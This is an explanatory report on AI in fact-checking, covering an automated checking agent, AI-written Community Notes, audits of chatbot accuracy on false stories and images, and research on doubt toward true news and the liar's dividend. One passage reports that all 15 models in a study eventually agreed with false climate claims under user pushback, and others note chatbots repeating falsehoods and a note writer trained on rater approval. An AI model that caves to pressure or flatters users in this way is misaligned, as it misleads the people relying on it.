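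Many of the other checks drew on older debunkings of the same or a similar picture, which Caulfield considers normal in fact-checking. The average member of EDMO, the European network, takes nearly two months to publish 82 fact-checks. Caulfield predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process that handles claims in batches, and he expects the profession to thrive.

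The test shows that one experienced person can already produce drafts at this speed. It is much weaker evidence of their quality, because Caulfield graded his own system's work and published no error rate. A stronger test would mix the agent's checks with professionals' checks of the same photos and have outside fact-checkers grade them without knowing which were which. Even if the graders found no errors, the sample of 82 checks is so small that the true error rate could still be as high as 3.6%, at 95% confidence.

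Viral photos may also be easier to check than, say, a dispute over a minister's unpublished figures, because software can often find earlier copies of a photo online. The agent could not read SynthID, the invisible watermark in the Bieber picture. Caulfield checked for that watermark himself, in about thirty seconds, on a picture of John F. Kennedy having a back brace fastened, and found that somebody had made or edited the picture with AI. But Kennedy did wear a brace, and a medical review calls its role in his death disputed, so simply labelling the picture "fake" would have misled people.

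Caulfield accepts that a person must validate the drafts. If each draft takes ten minutes, 82 drafts need almost 14 hours, or close to two working days, and the agent can produce another 82 the next night. The backlog would then build up at the review stage. A reviewer who hurried to clear it would miss some of the errors that review is supposed to catch.

### AI-written Community Notes

X already publishes AI-written fact-checks in large numbers. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that people and language models both write notes while only people rate them. X accepted the first AI writer in September 2025. A note still appears only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

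Anyone can build an AI writer for Community Notes, but it has to qualify before it can submit notes for rating. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. At least 95% of a new writer's 50 latest practice notes must contain working links, and at least 98% must pass a check for abuse. Another model estimates whether the notes address the claim and avoid opinion. Of 65 accounts that started this process, 32 went on to submit notes for rating.

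After that, a writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the total. If raters find 18 of 100 notes helpful and 8 unhelpful, and reach no verdict on the other 74, the hit rate is 10%, which allows 50 notes a day. A hit rate of 20% allows the maximum of 500. People would have a hit rate of about 1.4%, because raters find 10.4% of their notes helpful and 9.0% unhelpful.

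X runs the largest AI writer itself. This Community Writer uses versions of Grok, the chatbot built into X, and works through feeds of posts that users have questioned, for instance by requesting a note. The largest feed shrank as follows between 2 and 29 June 2026:

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| Entered the feed | 682,889 |
| Passed a filter that predicts which posts will get a helpful note | 116,649 |
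| Got a draft note | 76,787 |
| Got a note that went to raters | 8,981 |
| Got a note that raters found helpful | 946 |

The first filter removed 83% of the posts. It also removed about a quarter of those in the feed on which people had written a helpful note, so it missed many posts that people thought worth correcting. Other models then rejected most of the drafts, for example because the source did not match the picture in the post.

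In that month the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters found helpful. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% only from people. Miller and colleagues credit AI writers with helping to raise the daily number of helpful notes, which had long been too low, by 86% in about a year.

The gain in speed is smaller. Half of the posts had been up for more than three hours when they entered the largest feed. On the hypothetical curve used earlier for late notes, a post has had about 30% of its views by then, and the note still needs around ten ratings from volunteers. The Community Writer saves volunteers time by deleting notes that get poor early ratings.

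Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. Li and Bakker (2026), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran a more independent test in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, though both had worked with X's staff on the 2025 proposal. Their own AI writer published 1,614 notes from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings.

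On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 1, centrist raters scored human notes at about 0.79 and AI notes about 0.10 higher. Left-leaning raters preferred the AI notes by nearly as much, but the gap among right-leaning raters was only about 0.01. Raters also tended to describe the AI notes as more neutral and better sourced.

Yet only 13% of the AI notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this to timing. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so most human notes were posted earlier and collected more ratings, and X's algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores, 0.21 against 0.18.

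The AI notes did best on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are easy to find. They had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where fact-checkers most need extra capacity.

All of these results measure rater approval. The Community Writer trains on past ratings, so it learns to write notes that raters will approve. This usually favours accuracy because raters reward good sources, but it would not if people on both sides shared a mistaken belief, a case that worried the Oversight Board. X has since introduced Collaborative Notes (February 2026), in which Grok writes a draft and contributors refine it through ratings and suggestions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

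### Asking a chatbot

Many people now ask chatbots to check claims. On X, a user can tag Grok under a post and ask whether it is true. *Fact-check?* (2026), which reviews several studies, reports that users sent 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. That is about 6,400 a day, roughly ten times the number of fact-checks the world's fact-checking projects might publish daily. Some users were mocking the poster, but most seem to have had real doubts.

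Outside X, using AI to check news is still uncommon. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Of those users, 33% ask chatbots to assess how reliable a news source is, or about 3% of everyone surveyed.

Chatbots could still help fact-checks reach many more people, because they remove most of the obstacles to finding them. A user doesn't need to know the name of a fact-checking organisation or hope that one has covered the claim. The answer arrives within seconds, in the place where the doubt arose. Chatbots also work across languages. Caulfield told NPR that a chatbot found and summarised the only debunking of one conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish.

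In the earlier example, a false video had 200,000 believers, and a fact-check that reached 3% of them changed 1,500 minds. Suppose instead that 10% of the believers, or 20,000 people, ask a chatbot, which debunks the video for 15,000 of them and gives the other 5,000 a muddled or wrong answer. If it persuades a quarter of the 15,000, then 3,750 people change their minds, but some of the 5,000 may come away more confident in the video than before.

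Ten percent is optimistic, because people who believe a video have little reason to ask about it. The Reuters Institute also found that chatbots are most popular with people who already follow the news closely. Among "news lovers", 18% use them for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. On X, Grok's replies often reach small audiences. But users seldom ask Grok about the posts that get Community Notes, so Grok and Community Notes may complement each other.

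### How often the answers are right

In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six leading chatbots 30 questions each about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They asked about each story once neutrally and once as if it were true. For instance, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled, and every chatbot corrected the premise.

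On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than either, and Bing's failed to debunk the stories in most cases. Google objected that few people ask such questions and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context.

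Every story in the test was false, so a chatbot that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. In ordinary use, mistakes about true claims matter too, for the same reason as with AI detectors. If 80% of the posts people ask about are true, and a chatbot correctly judges 90% of the true posts and 90% of the false ones, nearly a third of its "false" verdicts will be wrong.

In an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues (2024), AI fact-checks could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones, because people came to doubt true headlines that the AI had wrongly called false and to believe false ones when its verdict was uncertain. Models have since changed and now rarely decline to answer. By 2025 the chatbots in NewsGuard's audit answered every question, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). NewsGuard (2025) reported that they repeated false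 claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. The 2026 results look better, but the questions differed, and NPR did not measure what readers believed afterwards.

Chatbots have the most trouble with new pictures and video. From February 2026, Full Fact asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT neutral questions about claims just before publishing its fact-checks, and asked again afterwards. In five months it recorded 39 major errors. Of these, 33 came before publication, and at least 27 of those 33 concerned an image or a video. When shown an AI-made picture of a rally in Wigan, Grok described it as real, a Gemini model identified it as the back of a bus, and ChatGPT identified it as a car boot sale. Chatbots also mistook real material for fake, as when a Gemini model dismissed genuine footage of a market fire as AI-generated.

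The 39 errors do not give an error rate without the number of questions. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the developer interface, not the consumer version of ChatGPT, and had supplied links to posts instead of the pictures themselves. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims on a retest. But Google ran that retest after Full Fact contacted it, when the chatbot could draw on published fact-checks.

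Those fact-checks made a large difference. Every model that had accepted a fake photo of a broken Ryanair window corrected itself once Full Fact's article was online. But the corrections were not always reliable. Two Gemini models still called a fake image of Earth real, and Grok fixed one error about Zohran Mamdani but then wrongly denied that he was the mayor of New York.

Chatbots do better on more settled questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from Full Fact's new benchmark, staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. They assessed the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation on the most sensitive civic questions. But some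 gave outdated information as current or presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout it. The benchmark covers everyday questions, so it is a limited guide to how well chatbots handle a viral rumour.

How well chatbots answer also depends on the language. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an audit of six chatbots that compared their answers about news from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. The chatbots did worse in Hindi, and nine of the ten websites they cited most were mainly in English. People in countries with few fact-checkers therefore also get the weakest automated checks.

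Finally, a chatbot may abandon a correct answer if the user argues. In a study backed by UNESCO and University College London, all 15 models eventually agreed with false climate claims when users pushed back, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026). Caulfield has found that asking a chatbot to recheck the evidence usually improves its answer. Someone who insists on a rumour may therefore get a worse answer than someone who asks for the sources.

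### Where the evidence comes from

The strongest argument against leaving fact-checking to AI is that AI's accuracy depends on people who publish reliable evidence. Full Fact's repeat questions and DeVerna's test both support this argument. NPR reported that Morgan Wack, who led the study of election rumours on Twitter, has found that AI tools are less accurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and other researchers also found that including fact-checks in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers.

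The pro-Russian Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, and NewsGuard concluded that it aimed to influence chatbots more than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). By 2026 the effect seemed modest. NPR found that AI answers cited state-aligned sites about as often as search results did. However, such sites appeared more often in answers where Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, failed to debunk a story than in those where it succeeded.

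Chatbots may also weaken the organisations they rely on. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 4% of respondents always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from a search engine, mainly because far fewer people use chatbots for news. A fact-check that improves many chatbot answers might bring its publisher few readers and little income. If publishers then produced fewer fact-checks, chatbots would have less evidence about new rumours.

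An AI agent can check a claim without waiting for a fact-check if the evidence is already online. Caulfield's agent found an interview, a press announcement and an old film-set photograph, none of which came from a fact-checker. In the first hours after an attack or a hurricane, such evidence may not be online, and NewsGuard found in 2025 that chatbots had become more likely to repeat falsehoods during breaking news.

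### Who decides?

AI verdicts are often judged by how well they agree with those of professional fact-checkers, but professionals often disagree with one another. *Fact-check?* describes a study in which three fact-checkers rated 188 posts that users had asked about. Grok-3, an older model, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. With so few posts, that gap could easily be due to chance. These similar agreement rates do not show that Grok or the fact-checkers were right.

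People also choose which AI to ask. Users who asked Grok leaned Republican, and those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. If the two bots disagreed about a politician, each side could believe a neutral machine had confirmed its view. Grok's replies also don't need ratings before they appear, as community notes do.

*The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* summarises interviews with 29 fact-checking practitioners, who thought AI could speed up verification but worried about bias and a poor grasp of context. The interviewers, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, recommend combining AI tools, community notes and professionals. In the same collection, Asmolov warns that authoritarian governments can turn AI systems into channels for their own narratives. He would rather have AI set out competing interpretations and their assumptions than rule on the truth. For the oil claim, that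 would mean showing all three counts.

Full Fact and Caulfield disagree less than their headlines suggest. Full Fact says chatbots can be a useful starting point but cannot replace human judgement, and Caulfield wants a person to validate each draft. It is unclear how much of the investigation that person should repeat. An editor who only reads the draft relies on the agent to have found the evidence that matters, and nobody has yet measured how often it misses some.

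## Does the flood of fakes make people doubt true news?

People can be misinformed by believing false stories or by refusing to believe true ones. Most fact-checks address false belief. But if fakes, or warnings about fakes, make people suspicious of everything, they will believe fewer true stories too.

A small rise in doubt about true news can cause more mistakes than a larger drop in belief in fakes prevents, because most news is true. Suppose someone sees 95 true stories and five false ones, and believes 80% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. They doubt 19 true stories and believe two false ones, which makes 21 mistakes. A warning about fakes then lowers their belief in true stories to 75% and in false ones to 20%. Their discernment, the gap between the two figures, has improved from 40 points to 55. But they now doubt about 24 true stories and believe one false one, so they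 make about 25 mistakes.

### People already lean towards doubt

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 experimental articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of real-world news items, both true and false. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of 303 comparisons, by an average of 1.12 standard deviations. This gap is large, so most people can tell the two apart when a researcher asks them to.

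Pfänder and Altay then compared the mistakes people made on true and false news. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), people rated false stories about 0.36 on average and true ones about 0.60, so they were off by about 0.36 on false news and 0.40 on true news. Across all the studies, this lean towards doubt was small, at 0.32 standard deviations. Among the 42,074 participants whose individual ratings were available, 59% leaned towards doubt and 35% towards belief.

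People were too sceptical of news that did not suit their political side, by 0.58 standard deviations, but showed no clear tendency to believe or doubt news that did. They were about equally good at telling true from false in both cases. They were also more sceptical of headlines shown with a picture and an opening sentence, as on Facebook, than of plain-text headlines.

The main weakness of this evidence is the choice of headlines. Nearly all the studies took their false news from fact-checking sites, and fact-checkers probably prefer claims they can show to be clearly false, and such claims are easier to reject. Three articles instead used headlines that software collected from news outlets as they were published. In those studies, all American, people were worse at telling true from false and leaned towards belief. The lean towards doubt may therefore partly result from how researchers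 pick their headlines.

Pfänder and Altay finished their literature search in March 2024, before the surge of AI war videos in 2025 and 2026, so the surge did not cause whatever tendency towards doubt people showed in these studies.

### Do fact-checks lower belief in true claims?

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested whether efforts against misinformation have this side effect. In autumn 2022 they showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two posts on an imitation of Facebook. Depending on the group, the posts contained fact-checks, tips on judging news, or news coverage of misinformation. Participants then rated several true and false claims, and a control group rated them too. These were the changes in the United States, in points on the rating scale:

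| What participants saw | Belief in false claims | Belief in true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks that focused on who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-checks that focused on the claim itself | −0.37 | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting biased news | No clear change | −0.10 |
| Coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| The same coverage, noting that misinformation is not widespread | −0.27 | −0.13 |

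The fact-checks lowered belief in false claims at least three times as much as belief in true ones, and were the only approach that improved discernment. Ordinary news coverage of misinformation lowered belief in both by about the same amount, so its audience became more skeptical but no better at telling true from false. In Poland, the fact-checks that focused on the claim lowered belief in false claims by 0.29 and in true ones by 0.16, and discernment did not clearly improve. The effects in Hong Kong were too small to distinguish from chance.

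Better discernment does not always mean better accuracy overall, as the example of the 100 stories shows. With the figures in the table's top row, a person who saw more than about three true claims for every false one would lose more accuracy than they gained, if the effects applied equally to every claim. But believing one dangerous rumour can matter more than doubting several true reports about parliament. Both the benefit and the harm had gone when Hoes and colleagues surveyed the American participants again a week later. In the longer South African experiment, the gain in discernment came almost entirely from doubting false stories.

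Researchers can separate judgement from suspicion with signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise. It uses the share of true stories a person accepts, *H*, and the share of false stories they accept, *F*. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the bell curve. Sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), measures how well the person tells true from false. Bias, *c* = −½(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)), measures how readily they reject stories of either kind. An invented example shows how the two can come apart:

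| | True stories accepted | False stories accepted | Sensitivity *d′* | Bias *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| More suspicious of everything | 60% | 21% | 1.06 | 0.28 |
| A better judge | 74% | 26% | 1.29 | 0 |

If a study measured only belief in false stories, the suspicious person would seem to have improved more, because their belief fell by nine points and the better judge's fell by four.

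Researchers who have used this method to study training against misinformation disagree. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants on inoculation, which uses games or short videos to teach people about manipulation techniques before they meet them. They found that it improved sensitivity without making people more likely to reject everything. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes their analysis as a direct rebuttal of an earlier one that covered only eight studies.

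By contrast, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and found that inoculation and media literacy training made people more sceptical overall but no better at telling true from false. Paying people for correct answers improved their judgement without making them more sceptical. The two analyses covered different sets of experiments, which may explain part of the disagreement. In slides from June 2025, Pfänder and Altay (*Belief in & interventions against misinformation*) concluded that it was still unclear whether such methods improve judgement or only add scepticism.

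### The liar's dividend

Doubt about true news can also benefit people who have something to hide. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, called this benefit the liar's dividend. They pointed out that it grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, because someone caught on a genuine recording can then more plausibly call it a fake. Even accurate teaching about fakes could therefore help liars.

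Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the idea in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal in which a former politician had made offensive remarks. Some read a written report, and others watched a video. Some then read a statement in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents. The control group in most of the experiments saw no response from the politician:

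| | "Nobody can know what is true" | "My opponents are behind this" |
|---|---|---|
| Support after a written report | +0.17 standard deviations | +0.21 standard deviations |
| Support after a video, February 2021 | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Support after a video, November 2022 | No clear gain | Gain |

A gain of 0.21 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile of support to about the 58th. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34% after a written report. The lie worked on independents and, to a lesser extent, even on supporters of the other party.

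Three of the four tests using video, the kind of evidence that worried Chesney and Citron, found no liar's dividend. The exception came just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. Awareness of deepfakes had also grown by then, with the share of people who had never heard of them falling from 22% to 8%. If that awareness explains the exception, the dividend for video may be larger now, because video generators have become much better and more familiar since these experiments ended.

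It is also uncertain how much of the dividend depends on fakes. In a separate experiment, the politician either claimed misinformation, simply denied the story or apologised. Claiming misinformation won 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but its lead over a plain denial, which politicians could use long before deepfakes existed, was small enough to be due to chance.

In the experiment with the clearest question, the share of participants who believed the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%. Belief did not clearly change in the earlier experiments. Some people may have supported the politician more because they liked the defiance or wanted a reason to stay loyal.

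A fact-check can cancel the liar's dividend. In one experiment by Schiff and colleagues, the politician's denial raised support by only 0.08 standard deviations, and the gain disappeared when a fact-check rejecting the denial followed. Outside an experiment, many people who heard the denial would never see the fact-check.

In court, a claim of fakery can be useful even if it convinces nobody. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), an article on the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who responds to a video of himself giving an unlawful order by saying that somebody cloned his voice. Even if the judges don't believe him, the prosecution presumably has to spend time proving that the recording is genuine.

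### Real pictures from Tehran

When Israeli strikes hit Tehran on 13 June 2025, the early false claims were about genuine pictures, according to *The First AI War* by Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking organisation based in Canada. Some people said that a photograph of a corpse in the rubble came from Syria, but it was real and from Tehran. Factnameh's staff had prepared for the usual wave of old pictures with new captions, but at first they found none, because people in the city were posting so many pictures of their own.

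That accusation didn't depend on AI. For years, people had seen pictures from Syria in posts about other wars, so they could reasonably suspect another case. The AI-made scenes of Tel Aviv in ruins began to spread only after Iran had fired missiles in return.

Later, a video showed a rocket striking a busy Tehran street and throwing cars into the air. It was authentic, but many people online dismissed it as AI-generated propaganda for the Iranian government. They had already seen plenty of fabricated footage, including some from Iranian state media. The *Tehran Times* had posted an AI-made video of a ruined Tel Aviv and left it up after Factnameh debunked it.

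People who knew that Iranian state outlets had published fakes had some reason to be suspicious of the street video, but they were wrong to treat that suspicion as proof. The video also supported the government's account of the war, and Pfänder and Altay's results suggest that people who opposed the government would have been quicker to reject it. The doubters were ordinary users, so this was not quite the liar's dividend, in which the person accused dismisses the evidence.

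Factnameh concluded that trust erodes as AI fakes become more common and that people "begin to question everything". Its staff could see the comments on the video but did not measure how many viewers doubted it or how many would have doubted it before AI video existed.

One of the few figures on this question comes from Sudan. Early in the war between the army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, the army's supporters claimed that the group's leader, known as Hmedti, was dead and that any footage of him was fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) cites a survey by the Sudanese outlet Beam Reports of 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumour. The survey found that 52.6% thought the video was real, while 47.4% distrusted it or were unsure. Deepfake detection had found no sign that the footage was synthetic.

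Some of that doubt had nothing to do with AI, since other rumours held that the man in the footage was a double or a twin. Prominent politicians had also confirmed the death, and a third of 557 respondents said the news had made them happy. Many people therefore had a motive to believe the rumour and apparent authority for doing so. The possibility that the video was made with AI gave them a way to dismiss it.

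### The missing "true" verdict

Someone who doubts a real video will seldom find a fact-check confirming it. Morgan Wack and Patrick Warren measured this gap in *Fact-check?*, using 47,899 posts from January and February 2026 in which X users asked Grok whether something was true. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true. Users who asked about a post were therefore about as likely to be doubting something accurate as something false.

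That result depends on Grok, which makes mistakes. Perplexity judged a sample of the same posts and agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Two AI tools can share the same errors, but the estimate stayed close to half under every definition that Wack and Warren tried. Other ways of checking claims produce far fewer "true" verdicts:

| Source of the verdict | Share that were "true" |
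|---|---|
| Grok, on posts that users questioned | 51.4% |
| Community Notes that contributors wrote on those posts | 27.3% |
| Professional fact-checkers, 1995–2025 | 8.0% |

Contributors to Community Notes wrote 2,981 notes confirming that a questioned post was accurate. X displayed none of them, because its code displays only notes that call a post misleading. Raters had marked the confirming notes helpful more often than the critical ones, 60.6% of the time versus 50.0%. X stopped giving the confirming notes a status in March 2022, saying that raters often felt an accurate post did not need a note. It restored some statuses later that year, but not "helpful".

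Professional fact-checkers have also become less likely to confirm claims, partly because of how they choose them. "True" verdicts fell from 13% of their output in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. Some fact-checkers, like FactCheck.org, drop claims that turn out to be true, and social media work pushes fact-checkers towards posts that already look false. Those who let the public choose the questions will confirm many more claims. Wisconsin Watch, a local newsroom that answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, gave a "true" verdict in 73.7% of its checks.

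A "true" verdict could help in several ways. In the Olympic study, the effects of confirmations lasted much better than those of corrections. Wack and Warren also cite a four-country experiment in which people were more willing to engage with a correction worded as a confirmation than with one worded as a refutation. In a case like the street video, confirming that the video is real answers people's question, while debunking some other video might only add to their suspicion.

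Confirming true claims also takes time that a small team could spend on a harmful falsehood, and it may make people warier of true posts that haven't been confirmed, as the "TRUE" stamps did. An accurate post can also be misleading. Fact-checkers could limit these problems by confirming only claims that many people wrongly doubt.

Wack and Warren's data also suggest that AI fakes were not the main thing people doubted. About 90% of the questions Grok answered were about a statement of fact, and only 5% were about whether a picture or video was real. The 5% figure is probably too low, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "is this true" and "fact-check this", which would have missed anyone who simply asked Grok "is this AI?"

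### Is AI lowering trust in news?

Only 37% of people in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey said they trusted most news most of the time, the lowest since the series began in 2015. Trust fell in 29 of the 48 markets, and by at least five points in 19 of them. The falls were sharpest in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*. Concern about fake news rose by four points over the same year.

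AI may well have contributed to both trends, but the Reuters Institute offers other explanations for the fall in trust. People trust institutions and leaders less in general, and prominent politicians attack journalists. People also get more of their news from social media, video networks and chatbots.

A shift towards getting news from social media can lower overall trust even if nobody changes their mind about any source. Suppose people trust 45% of the news they get directly from news organisations and 25% of the news they get on social media. If social media grows from 30% to 40% of their news, overall trust falls from 39% to 37%. The survey found that trust in the most widely used news brands has held up better than trust in news overall, which fits this explanation well. If fakes were making people doubt all journalism, trust in those brands should have fallen about as much.

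The differences between countries are also hard to explain with AI alone. People almost everywhere can use the same video generators, but trust did not fall in 19 of the 48 markets. A stronger test would compare each country's change in trust with the number of AI fakes people there saw, but the survey did not measure exposure to fakes.

Experiments can better isolate the effects of fakes and warnings. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), brief tips on visual errors helped people recognise AI-made images without reducing their trust in authentic ones. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), reading a briefing on manipulation tactics raised the chance that a person would rank a true claim above a false one from 76% to 80%, but did not significantly widen the average gap between ratings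 of true and false claims. Both studies tested judgements of particular images or claims, not trust in news organisations.

Studies that measured trust in the media found little change after a single exposure. Most of the approaches that Hoes and colleagues tested did not affect it. In Schiff and colleagues' experiments, people who heard a politician call a story misinformation trusted the media no less than people who heard no response. Their trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower than that of people who heard an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the journalists were right.

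Repeated exposure may matter more than a single lesson. The deepfake study contrasts its brief tips with earlier research in which people who trained repeatedly became more likely to call any image synthetic. Following a war on social media is closer to that repeated training, because people see fakes and warnings about fakes every day for weeks.
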